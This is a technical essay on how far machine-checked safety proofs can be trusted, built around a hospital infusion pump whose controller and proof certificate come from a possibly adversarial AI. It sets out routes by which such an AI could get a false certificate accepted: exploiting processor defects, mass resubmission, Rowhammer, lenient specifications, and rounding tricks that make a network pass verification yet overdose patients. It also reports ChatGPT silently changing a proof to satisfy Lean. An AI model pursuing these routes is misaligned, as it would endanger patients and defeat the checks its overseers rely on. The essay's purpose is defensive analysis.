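Some chips leave the factory with a defect that makes them occasionally produce a wrong result without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and Meta (2025) warns that it can go unnoticed for long periods. In one case at Meta, a defective processor computed 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of about 156, and rows went missing from a database. At Alibaba, some processors occasionally miscalculated checksums, so an application treated good data as corrupt and kept repeating requests. A false alarm like Alibaba's would waste a proof checker's time, but an undetected error like Meta's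 could make it accept a false proof.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent data corruption (*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, 2025). The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. These are lower bounds, because tests miss some defective chips. Manufacturers test newer generations more thoroughly, but the problem has not improved much.

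Known defective processors gave wrong outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. Machine-learning chips running real training jobs had a similar rate. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, also give a defect rate of one processor in 1,000, but note that there is no public data on how often ordinary programs in large fleets go wrong.

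The hospital could not rely on testing its server once. On one Google platform, testing before deployment found only 12 percent of the defective machines. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 defective graphics processors at ByteDance, found that faults often appeared only as the hardware aged. Standard test programs missed over 60 percent of the company's defective devices.

Testing is difficult because a defect may appear only in particular circumstances. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) distinguish consistent from inconsistent errors. With a consistent error, the processor produces the same wrong result whenever it executes a certain instruction on certain inputs. An inconsistent error also depends on what else the processor has been doing.

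To illustrate this, the researchers simulated a small RISC-V processor with one signal stuck at 1. The stuck signal marked a number as ready to use even if it was still on its way from memory. A test program multiplied the same two numbers twice in a row. The first multiplication used a zero in place of the missing number and gave a wrong result. The number had arrived by the second multiplication, so that result was right.

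Vavelidou and colleagues used this effect to find defects with a tool that duplicates instructions in an ordinary program and compares the results. They ran the resulting tests on over 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective, and analysed 100 that failed. Only one of the 100 produced errors on tests that repeated a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences, in some cases a full program. A server could therefore pass a simple arithmetic test and still make a mistake while checking the pump's certificate.

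### Memory errors and Rowhammer

A server's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which a defect, radiation or electrical interference can change. In a 2009 study of Google's servers, Bianca Schroeder, Eduardo Pinheiro and Wolf-Dietrich Weber found that more than 8 percent of memory modules had at least one error a year. If each affected module had exactly one error, the chance of an error in a given module during a 100-second check would be about 1 in 4 million, but many had far more than one.

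Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside each word. The usual kind corrects any single wrong bit in a word and detects any two. The hospital should insist on it, because a flipped bit could change the dose limit in the statement.

Memory failures that stop the machine are much less dangerous. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, there were 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes 17 percent of them to memory failures. That is about one memory failure per 300,000 hours of processor use. A proof check that stopped this way would give no verdict, and the hospital would run it again.

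Rowhammer is a way to cause memory errors deliberately. Memory stores bits as charges in rows of cells, and refreshes each row many times a second. Each time the processor opens a row, it slightly disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even if the program has no permission to access it.

Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that repeatedly accessing one row of memory could flip bits in nearby rows in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. In some modules, 139,000 accesses were enough. Manufacturers added defences, but in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules they tested, which came from one large manufacturer. On one machine, they used the flipped bits to gain full control in under two minutes. Error-correcting memory makes the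 attack harder but does not rule it out, because an attacker may be able to flip three or more bits in the same word, which the error correction may not detect.

Rowhammer undermines the isolation an operating system provides. Even seL4's integrity proof assumes that memory holds what the processor last wrote there. If the AI's code runs on the same server as the checker, it could try to flip a bit in the checker's memory. The attack looks much harder if the server receives only a certificate, because the AI would have to make the checker itself repeatedly read the right rows of memory, and the processor's caches serve most repeated reads without accessing them.

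### A random fault in a 100-second check

Suppose the hospital checks a false certificate for 100 seconds on a randomly chosen server. Google's figures give a rough upper estimate of the chance that a defective processor turns "reject" into "accept":

- The chance that the processor is defective is about 1 in 1,000.
- A typical defective processor gives 0.00082 wrong outputs per hour.
- The check lasts 1/36 of an hour.

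Multiplying these gives

0.001 × 0.00082 × 1/36 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1 in 44 million.

This estimate counts every wrong output as a false "accept", which is too pessimistic. The checker rejects a false certificate when it reaches a bad step. A fault can change that verdict only if it affects that step or the data the step uses, and the checker then gets through the rest of the certificate. Most other faults would crash the checker, make it reject a valid step, or have no effect. Nobody has measured what fraction of a proof checker's wrong outputs are false "accepts", but if it were one in 1,000, the chance of a false "accept" would be about 1 in 44 billion.

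The estimate may also be too optimistic, because it uses the median error rate, and a few very bad chips could make the average much higher than the median. The last column below therefore assumes that every defective processor always accepts a false certificate. In each case, the hospital installs the controller only if all runs accept.

| Procedure | Chance of a false "accept" at the median error rate | Chance if every defective processor always accepts |
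|---|---|---|
| One run | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two runs on one machine, unrelated errors | 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ | Not applicable |
| Two runs on one machine, same error both times | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 1,000 |
| One run on each of two machines | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in a million |
| One run on each of three machines | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 in a billion |

Running the check on a second machine is much better than running it twice on the first, because a defective processor is still defective during the second run, while another machine probably has no defect. For random faults, then, two or three ordinary servers can reasonably be called "extremely reliable hardware", in Tegmark and Omohundro's phrase. The smallest figures in the table should not be taken literally, because other causes of failure have probabilities far above 10⁻²³.

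### Faults that repetition does not remove

The table assumes that the machines fail independently. A design bug breaks this assumption because, as Vavelidou and colleagues note, it affects most or all chips in a manufacturing batch. The best-known example is the division bug in Intel's early Pentium processors, discovered in 1994. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave a result that was wrong from the fifth significant digit onwards. Repeating the calculation on other Pentiums with the bug would have given the same wrong answer.

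The hospital can reduce this risk by using processors from different manufacturers, preferably with different instruction sets, such as x86 and ARM. The two designs could still share a mistake, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A compiler bug might also affect both versions of the checker.

Machines in the same room can fail together, because a fault in the power supply or cooling could push several processors outside their operating conditions at once. Putting the machines in different buildings reduces this risk.

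Repetition also does not catch an error that occurs before the servers receive their data. If a bit of the dose limit flips on the computer that sends out the statement, every server checks the same wrong statement. Each server should therefore get the statement from a separately stored copy. If a single computer compares the verdicts, a fault in it can undo the benefit of repetition. The pump could instead require a separate digital signature from each server, though the hospital would then depend on the pump's chip to check the signatures correctly.

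### When an attacker chooses the certificate

A processor's average error rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker. Intel estimated that the Pentium bug would affect one in 9 billion random divisions, but anyone who knew a bad pair of numbers could trigger it every time. An AI that knew of a similar bug in the hospital's processors could try to write a certificate that made the checker perform the faulty operation at the decisive step.

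Defects in individual chips are harder to exploit. According to *SDCs in the Wild*, the errors they cause depend strongly on the data and differ from one device to another, so the AI would have to learn how the hospital's server fails. It might do so by submitting many certificates and watching for odd verdicts. But Google's engineers, with full access to their machines, often struggle to reproduce such errors, and chip manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of the chips that Google returned for analysis.

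The AI could also keep submitting false certificates until one gets through. With a 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ chance of success per attempt, it would need about 30 million attempts for an even chance of succeeding. At 100 seconds each, that would take a single server almost a century, but a thousand servers only five weeks. The hospital can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and investigating rejected certificates. It can also choose two machines at random after each certificate arrives, so that the AI cannot tailor a certificate to a known defect. Even if the AI could exploit every defective processor, a given false certificate would then get through only if both machines were defective, which has a chance of about one in a million.

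Random selection does not protect against a design bug that all the machines share, or against hostile code that could try Rowhammer on every server. The Plundervolt attack, published in 2019, used privileged software to lower an Intel processor's voltage until it multiplied incorrectly. Both attacks require the AI to run code on the target machine, so the hospital has a second reason to build the proof on a separate machine and send the checking servers only text.

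## Whether the checked statement describes the system that runs

Suppose a sound checker on faultless hardware has accepted the pump controller's certificate. The hospital then knows that one formal statement follows from the axioms, but not whether the statement means what its staff think, whether it is about the program on the pump, or whether the pump's chip does arithmetic as modeled in the proof.

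### Statements that are too weak

Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a Lean statement that looks like this claim but is much weaker. It requires (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 instead of *p* + *q* = *n*. These equations are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Choosing *p* = *q* = 3 therefore satisfies the statement for every even *n* from 6 upwards.

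All six kernel checks in Comparator Live, an online service, correctly accepted the proof, which is valid and uses no extra axioms. Karazoupis then tested the pair 3 and 3 against 999,998 even numbers, and the pair added up to only one of them, 6.

The hospital could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it wants the pump to deliver exactly the prescribed amount, and writes "prescribed minus delivered is zero". With Lean's subtraction, this rules out an underdose but allows a tenfold overdose. Comparator would not catch this, because it only checks that the AI has proved the hospital's own statement.

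Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, has an example of the opposite error, a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

Making the specification too strict is much less dangerous than making it too lenient, because the hospital then gets no proof and someone looks for the reason. When the specification is too lenient, the proof becomes easier and nobody has a reason to look for an error.

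### Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean code

Buzzard's first test is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the accompanying paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By his count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One example is a paper with a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

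A Lean expert can usually apply this test quickly, but not when the statement depends on many new definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the theorem's statement fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He says the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

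That is reasonable evidence for the classification, because the theorem would be false if a definition had left out one of the groups. It would be much weaker evidence for a safety claim, where the most worrying errors make the statement easier to prove.

Buzzard also wants someone to compile the code independently. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. According to Xena, nobody had yet applied all of Buzzard's tests to many of OpenAI's October papers, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

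### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity is a point where the equations stop making sense. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a Lean version.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean version and found two differences. To bound *m* derivatives of a certain function, the written proof uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5, which makes its result weaker. For a later bound, on a term involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean version has a different formula and proves it by a different argument.

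They explain why this happens with a simpler example, in which they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so. If an AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, nothing requires it to preserve the original argument, and abandoning a faulty one helps the code pass.

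Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct. They argue that the code does not show that the written proof is correct, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong. OpenAI seems not to have replied. In *NavierStokesAndEuler*, it describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers, which need not mean formalising every step of the written proofs.

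This kind of mismatch does little harm at the hospital, which acts on the theorem rather than the explanation. It could do harm later if engineers relied on a written explanation when modifying the controller.

A separate argument is about which theorem OpenAI proved. Option C of the official Navier-Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether the equations break down without such a force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. OpenAI was open about which options it had proved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes it as having established "statement 'C' (and also 'D')", where D is the corresponding option for periodic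 flows.

This dispute is closer to the hospital's situation. Experts had 26 years to study the official wording, yet an AI system solved the problem in a way few of them had considered. A specification for an infusion pump will get far less scrutiny.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can check, for every mathematical text, whether a formal statement matches its English version, because resolving an ambiguity can require solving problems even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). This result is about the worst case, and the hospital can stick to short, plain sentences about doses, but people would still have to compare those sentences with the Lean statement.

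### Hidden axioms and impossible assumptions

An AI could also try to prove its theorem by adding an axiom, such as "the dose never exceeds the limit". Comparator's check on axioms prevents this.

Assumptions inside the statement are harder to notice. Suppose the theorem is about every "valid pump". One file defines a valid pump as having a syringe at most 20 mm wide, and another adds that the syringe must be at least 25 mm wide. No pump meets both conditions, so the theorem is true of every valid pump only because there are none. CakeML's contradictory assumptions about data alignment caused the same problem.

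The hospital can guard against this by asking for two more proofs. One should show that a realistic pump satisfies all the assumptions. The other should show that a deliberately dangerous controller, such as one that delivers ten times the prescribed amount, violates the specification. Nobody could supply the second proof for the faulty "prescribed minus delivered" specification, so the hospital would discover its mistake.

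### Binding the proof to the installed program

A correct statement helps only if it is about the program on the pump. It is best if the statement contains the program's exact bytes, as the xv6 theorem does. But an ordinary pump cannot check a Lean proof, so it needs another way to recognise the certified program. The usual method uses a hash and a digital signature:

1. The server takes the program's bytes from the checked statement and computes their hash, a 256-bit number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the program gives a completely different hash.
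2. The server signs the hash, the pump model and a version number with a secret key.
3. The pump computes the hash of the program it receives. It then checks the signature using a public key that its software cannot change.
4. The pump repeats the check whenever it starts, in case the stored program has changed.

This adds several things to the trusted computing base (TCB), including the hash function. Because the AI writes the program, it could try to prepare two programs with the same hash, get the safe one certified and have the other one installed. With a good 256-bit hash function, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, too many to be feasible. With the older function MD5, an ordinary computer can find two files with the same hash in seconds. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, exploited this weakness to pass as software from Microsoft.

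The hospital must also trust the signing program, since it could sign something the checker never accepted. Anyone who steals the secret key can approve any program without a proof. The pump's start-up code must also run the same bytes that it hashed. If it reads the program from storage again after hashing it, an attacker could swap the program between the two reads.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, points out that a signature establishes only where a message came from. He proposes that AI agents attach to each action a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. His method turns the policy into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the policy holds, replacing "*x* = *y*" with (*x* − *y*)², "and" with addition, and "or" with multiplication. For a pump whose valve setting *v* is 1 when open, the rule "the dose *d*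 is zero or the valve is open" becomes *d*² × (*v* − 1)².

If every dose came with such a proof, the pump would not need to identify the program that chose it. The hospital would instead have to trust the translation into polynomials, the cryptography and the pump's own checking code. Gabbay notes that the proof would still not show that the policy was the right one.

### What an update does to the guarantee

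An update changes the program's bytes and so its hash, which means the old signature no longer matches. It shouldn't match, because the old proof was about a different program. But if a security flaw needs an urgent fix, the hospital has to choose between a certified program with a known flaw and a fixed program without a certificate. This is less of a problem if AI agents can repair the proof as quickly as they did for xv6.

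Signatures on old versions also remain valid. If the hospital finds a mistake in the specification for version 3 and releases version 4, an attacker could reinstall version 3. To prevent this, the pump can store the highest version number it has run and refuse to run any lower version.

Some changes do not affect the hash. Hospital pumps commonly read their dose limits from a drug library, a data file that pharmacists update. If the proof covers every possible limit *L*, it remains valid when the file changes. But if a misplaced decimal point makes the limit ten times too high, the proof guarantees only that the pump stays below that incorrect limit. If the proof fixes the value of *L*, the hospital needs a new certificate whenever a pharmacist changes that limit.

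### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Proofs often treat numbers as exact, but computer chips round them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because 16,777,217 needs one more binary digit than the format can store.

Suppose the pump uses this format to count the nanolitres it has delivered, adding them one at a time, and should stop after 20 million (20 mL). It is easy to prove that the pump stops if the proof assumes exact numbers. On the chip, the count sticks at about 16.8 million, so the pump keeps going until the syringe is empty.

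A conventional controller can avoid rounding errors by counting in whole numbers. Neural networks are harder to protect from them, because a single output may depend on millions of rounded multiplications and additions. Verifiers for neural networks often try to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input, such as noise in a sensor reading, cannot change the network's decision.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that attackers can exploit verifiers that neglect rounding. The paper first considers a complete verifier, which is supposed to settle every robustness question correctly. Given a trained network, its method efficiently searches for inputs that disprove the verifier's claims. An incomplete verifier may fail to reach a conclusion but should never wrongly call a network robust. Jia and Rinard designed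 networks that led one such verifier to give wrong results.

Around the same time, Dániel Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network so that a complete verifier missed it. Slightly changing the network's weights defeated this trick, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can also handle its own rounding correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network. Such a verifier gives bounds guaranteed to contain the network's exact output. But the deployed network produces a rounded output, which can depend on the order in which the chip does the additions.

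The sum of 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and 1 is exactly 1. A verifier that adds the two large numbers first gets 1, but a chip that first adds 1 to 16,777,216 loses the 1 and gets 0.

Szász and colleagues exploited such differences by building networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A crude attack on the pump would add a large multiple of (1 − sum) to the dose, where "sum" is the calculation above. The extra dose is zero in the verifier and on any machine that adds in the same order, but large on a chip that adds in the other order. An untrusted AI that designed the pump's network could therefore make the network pass every test on the hospital's server but overdose patients on the pump.

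Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must either model every floating-point operation accurately or allow conservatively for the error, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations. Conservative allowances can make the bounds on the network's output too wide to prove anything useful. An accurate model ties the proof to one chip and one order of operations, so a new software library could invalidate the proof. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed network's output takes much more computation than bounding the output it would have in exact arithmetic.

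A simpler remedy is to build the network with whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions does not matter as long as no number gets too large for its format. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn what a neural network has learned into conventional code would also avoid much of this difficulty, if it works.

### The world model and specification as assumptions

A theorem about the patient's safety, and not just the controller's outputs, has roughly this form:

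for every course of events *e*, if Model(*e*) and Runs(controller, *e*), then Safe(*e*).

Here Model(*e*) means that the motor, syringe and patient behave as the world model describes, Runs(controller, *e*) means that the pump runs the certified controller, and Safe(*e*) is the safety specification. The checker establishes only that Safe(*e*) follows from the other two. People choose the definitions of Model and Safe, and the checker accepts whatever they choose. If a real pump doesn't fit the model, the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing about that pump.

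Suppose the model describes a syringe 20 mm wide, and a nurse fits one 22 mm wide. The volume the pump delivers depends on the square of the width, so the patient gets 21 percent more than the controller calculates. Or suppose the model assumes that fluid moves only when the motor does. If the syringe is loose and hangs above the patient, gravity can empty it while the motor is off.

A more cautious model, of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, might allow any syringe width from 19 to 23 mm. A controller that cannot measure the width would have to stay below the limit with the widest syringe, so it would deliver at most 68 percent of the permitted dose with the narrowest. Too low a dose could also harm a patient, so the specification needs a lower limit too, and there may be no controller that satisfies both.

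A world model can also become wrong because people rely on the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to autonomous cars and then drive more aggressively around them. The pump's model might assume that a nurse responds to an alarm within five minutes. If nurses check certified pumps less often, that assumption may stop being true.

The safety specification can fail even if the model is accurate. If two pumps give a patient the same drug and each stays just below the hourly limit, the patient can get almost twice the limit. Each certificate is correct, but neither specification mentions the other pump. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that general terms such as "harm" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. A learned specification could contain mistakes that nobody wrote down, which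 makes them harder to find by reading.

The hospital can test part of the model while the pump is running. A flow sensor could compare the fluid that reaches the patient with the model's prediction and stop the pump if they differ. That would catch the wrong syringe and the siphoning, but not the second pump.

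## Which assumptions carry the safety claim

The hospital can decide where to focus its effort by drawing a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Here, the accident is the pump overdosing a patient even though the server accepted the controller's certificate.

### A fault tree for an overdose

Any one of three things is enough to cause this accident:

- **False acceptance:** the controller is unsafe, and the server accepts a false statement about it. The cause could be an inconsistent logic, flawed kernels, a compiler or runtime fault, an operating system that alters the statement or the verdict, or a hardware error.
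- **Mismatched statement:** the server accepts a true statement that does not describe what happens at the bedside. The specification may permit a harmful dose, the pump may hold a different program, or the syringe may not fit the world model.
- **Machine departure:** the right program is on the pump, but the pump's chip does not run it as the proof assumes, because of rounding, a defect or tampering.

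False acceptance requires the AI to write an unsafe controller and the server to miss the error, so a flawed checker might do no harm for years if the AI is honest and competent. But if the proved statement doesn't match the real system, harm can occur without either failure. For example, a nurse who fits the wrong syringe can cause an overdose even if the controller and its proof are correct.

Checking the proof with several kernels protects against a flaw in one of them, and using several servers protects against a defective processor. Neither helps if the logic is inconsistent or the specification is wrong. The pump's chip is harder to duplicate than the server, and it runs all year, whereas checking a certificate takes 100 seconds. If pump chips failed at the same rates as the server processors in Google's fleet, about one pump in 1,000 would have a defective chip, and in constant use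 that chip would produce about seven wrong outputs a year.

The best place for redundancy is directly below the top of the tree. Suppose the pump has a flow sensor with its own chip, which closes a valve once the patient has received the hourly limit, whatever the controller does. Unless the limit itself is unsafe, an overdose then requires both a failure somewhere in the tree and a failure of this cut-off.

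If the cut-off is very simple, it may have no design faults at all. Let *p* be the probability that the controller tries to give an overdose in a randomly chosen hour, and *q* the probability that the cut-off has any design fault. If the hospital knows both figures, it can calculate that the probability of an overdose through a design fault in that hour is at most *pq*. Multiplying them is valid because the engineers fixed the cut-off's design long before, so its faults do not depend on which hour is chosen. This makes a small cut-off attractive to verify, perhaps more so than the controller.

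### Adding up the probabilities

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that link *i* causes an overdose on a given pump within a year. Then

P(overdose) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*.

For two links, the exact probability that at least one causes an overdose is *p*₁ + *p*₂ minus the probability that both do. Leaving out the subtraction cannot make the result smaller, so the bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. The exact probability is also at least as large as the largest *pᵢ*.

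The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a certified pump. The first five values already include the chance that the controller was unsafe. The last column assumes that the AI sends the server only text and never runs code on it.

| Link | *pᵢ*, per million | Can the AI exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | Yes, through the certificate |
| Kernels | 100 | Yes, through the certificate |
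| Compiler and runtime | 10 | Yes, through the certificate |
| Operating system | 10 | With difficulty |
| Server's processor and memory | 1 | With difficulty |
| Wrong program on the pump | 100 | Only by attacking other hospital systems |
| Pump's chip | 300 | Yes, through the controller |
| World model | 10,000 | Yes, through the controller |
| Specification | 5,000 | Yes, through the controller |
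| **Sum** | **15,522** | |

With these values, the probability of an overdose is between 1 and about 1.6 percent. Making the kernels ten times as reliable reduces the sum to 15,432. Even a perfect logic, checker, compiler, operating system and server would only reduce it to 15,400, a fall of less than 1 percent. Halving the errors in the world model reduces it by about a third, to 10,522.

The cut-off helps even more. Suppose it fails independently one time in 100 and works against everything except a wrong specification. The other eight links then contribute about 105 instead of 10,522, and the sum falls to 5,105, almost all of it from the specification.

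The sum covers only one pump. In a hospital with 1,000 pumps, wrong syringes and similar mistakes would cause about ten overdoses a year at these rates. Flawed kernels would usually cause none, but they could affect every pump at once. Such a flaw would matter even more under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, in which the same few hundred lines of code would determine what runs on much of the world's hardware.

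### An opponent who picks the weakest link

These probabilities describe accidental errors. They lose most of their meaning if the AI that writes the certificate is searching for a flaw that would get a false certificate accepted. For example, the Pentium division bug rarely affected random inputs, but an AI that knew about it could choose inputs that triggered it.

The hospital can add up the risks from chance failures, but against an opponent it has to find the link that takes the least effort to break. Suppose the AI would need 1,000 hours of search to fool the kernels, 100 hours to exploit rounding on the pump's chip, and 10 hours to find a harmful dose that the specification permits. It will exploit the specification, so doubling the effort needed to fool the kernels gains the hospital nothing. Once the hospital repairs the specification, the AI needs 100 hours, and the chip becomes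 the link to work on.

The order of the links can therefore change completely. In the table, the kernels contribute less than 1 percent of the total, but an AI can attack them from anywhere by practising on its own copies of them. It can also exploit errors in the world model, though it cannot make a nurse fit the wrong syringe. For instance, pressure builds up in a blocked line, and when the blockage clears, the patient receives a sudden dose of the fluid behind it. If the model leaves this out, a controller that responds to a blockage by pushing harder could still have a valid safety proof.

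The hospital doesn't know the search times any better than it knows the probabilities. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) considers giving a proof a numerical value by estimating how likely each of its assumptions is to match reality. It calls such quantification "necessarily fraught" without a great deal of data to test it against. The fault tree is still useful without numbers, because it shows which links the hospital has not protected at all.

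### Where three verified systems failed

There is some evidence about accidental failures. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that its protocol, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, is correct. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

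| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and disk) | 11 | A Verdi client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A Chapar test checked the wrong value, so it always passed |
| Proved protocol code | 0 | None |

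All 11 shim-layer bugs broke an assumption the proofs made about the surrounding code. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. In the fault tree, these bugs and the two specification bugs are mismatched statements. For one of the specification bugs, the researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates.

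The most alarming bug would have let IronFleet's build tool accept any program, including one that asserted False. The distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The build tool read the first line of the output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line that reported the crash. This false acceptance involved no error in the logic or the prover's reasoning.

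The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, given that Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 in a year's bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are much larger and have many more users. They attribute the absence to redundancy. Proved code fails only if its developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer can cause a failure.

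The study provides less evidence about the other links. It excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so the lack of bugs found there means little. Nobody in the study was trying to get a false proof accepted, either. But the faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long, about the size of Metamath's verifier. A hospital that trusts this verifier because it is so short should read the script that calls it just as carefully.

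### The dispute over libcrux

A dispute in early 2026 concerned what counts as verified. Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and proves parts of it correct in F*, a proof-oriented language. Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, had found several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. In February, its *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) criticised Cryspen for advertising "the highest level of assurance".

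A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan accepted that libcrux had had bugs but wrote that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. One bug was in a fallback routine for certain processors, which Bhargavan had written but not tested on a machine that used it. Another was in an unverified wrapper around verified code. Users also have to trust the Rust compiler, the system libraries and the proof tools. Bhargavan pointed out that libcrux was still a pre-release version.

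The critics responded by examining the modules that Cryspen listed as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports three errors. Two are in the formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One formula should map 0 to 0 but can return 832. The Rust code was correct in both cases. The third error is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, all fit in a single bit.

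No proof tool could have verified that lemma, and according to Symbolic Software, none was run on it. By default, Cryspen's build settings accepted the proofs for slow modules without checking them, and no automated test changed the setting. A status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

So both sides may be right about the facts. Nobody has found a bug in verified code if "verified" means that a tool checked the proofs. But a user who relied on the status page would have counted the lemma's module as verified. Symbolic Software also complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them, while Bhargavan asks reviewers to be constructive and patient.

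The two sides roughly agree that most bugs occur in unverified code. In *Verification Theatre*, a paper from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification, nine of them in unverified code. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at sixteen across six projects. Bhargavan describes a similar pattern in HACL\*, an older library generated from 245,000 lines of verified F\*. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified C.

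The hospital should therefore add "nobody ran the check" to its tree as another cause of false acceptance. A setting could skip the check, or a script could treat a crash as success. A defence similar to one that Fonseca and colleagues recommend for verification tools takes little effort. Every day, the hospital can send its server a certificate known to be false and refuse to install anything unless the server rejects that certificate.

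### Whether to worry about the prover

Tegmark and Omohundro place their trust in proof and in secure hardware to check it. seL4's developers advise anyone worried about the seL4 proof to look first at its listed assumptions, such as boot code and hardware. The evidence on accidental failures supports this advice. The libcrux errors were in specifications, unverified code and unchecked proofs, and most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in the code around the proofs.

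However, that advice is about a fixed proof that people wrote in good faith and that anyone can recheck. The hospital receives new certificates from an AI that may be searching for flaws in the checker, and Lean's developers had to fix seven soundness bugs in a month after people and AI models searched for them. The hospital can follow the advice for seL4, and probably for con-leche's soundness proof once several kernels have rechecked it, but it should still worry about the checker when it relies on the pump's certificate.

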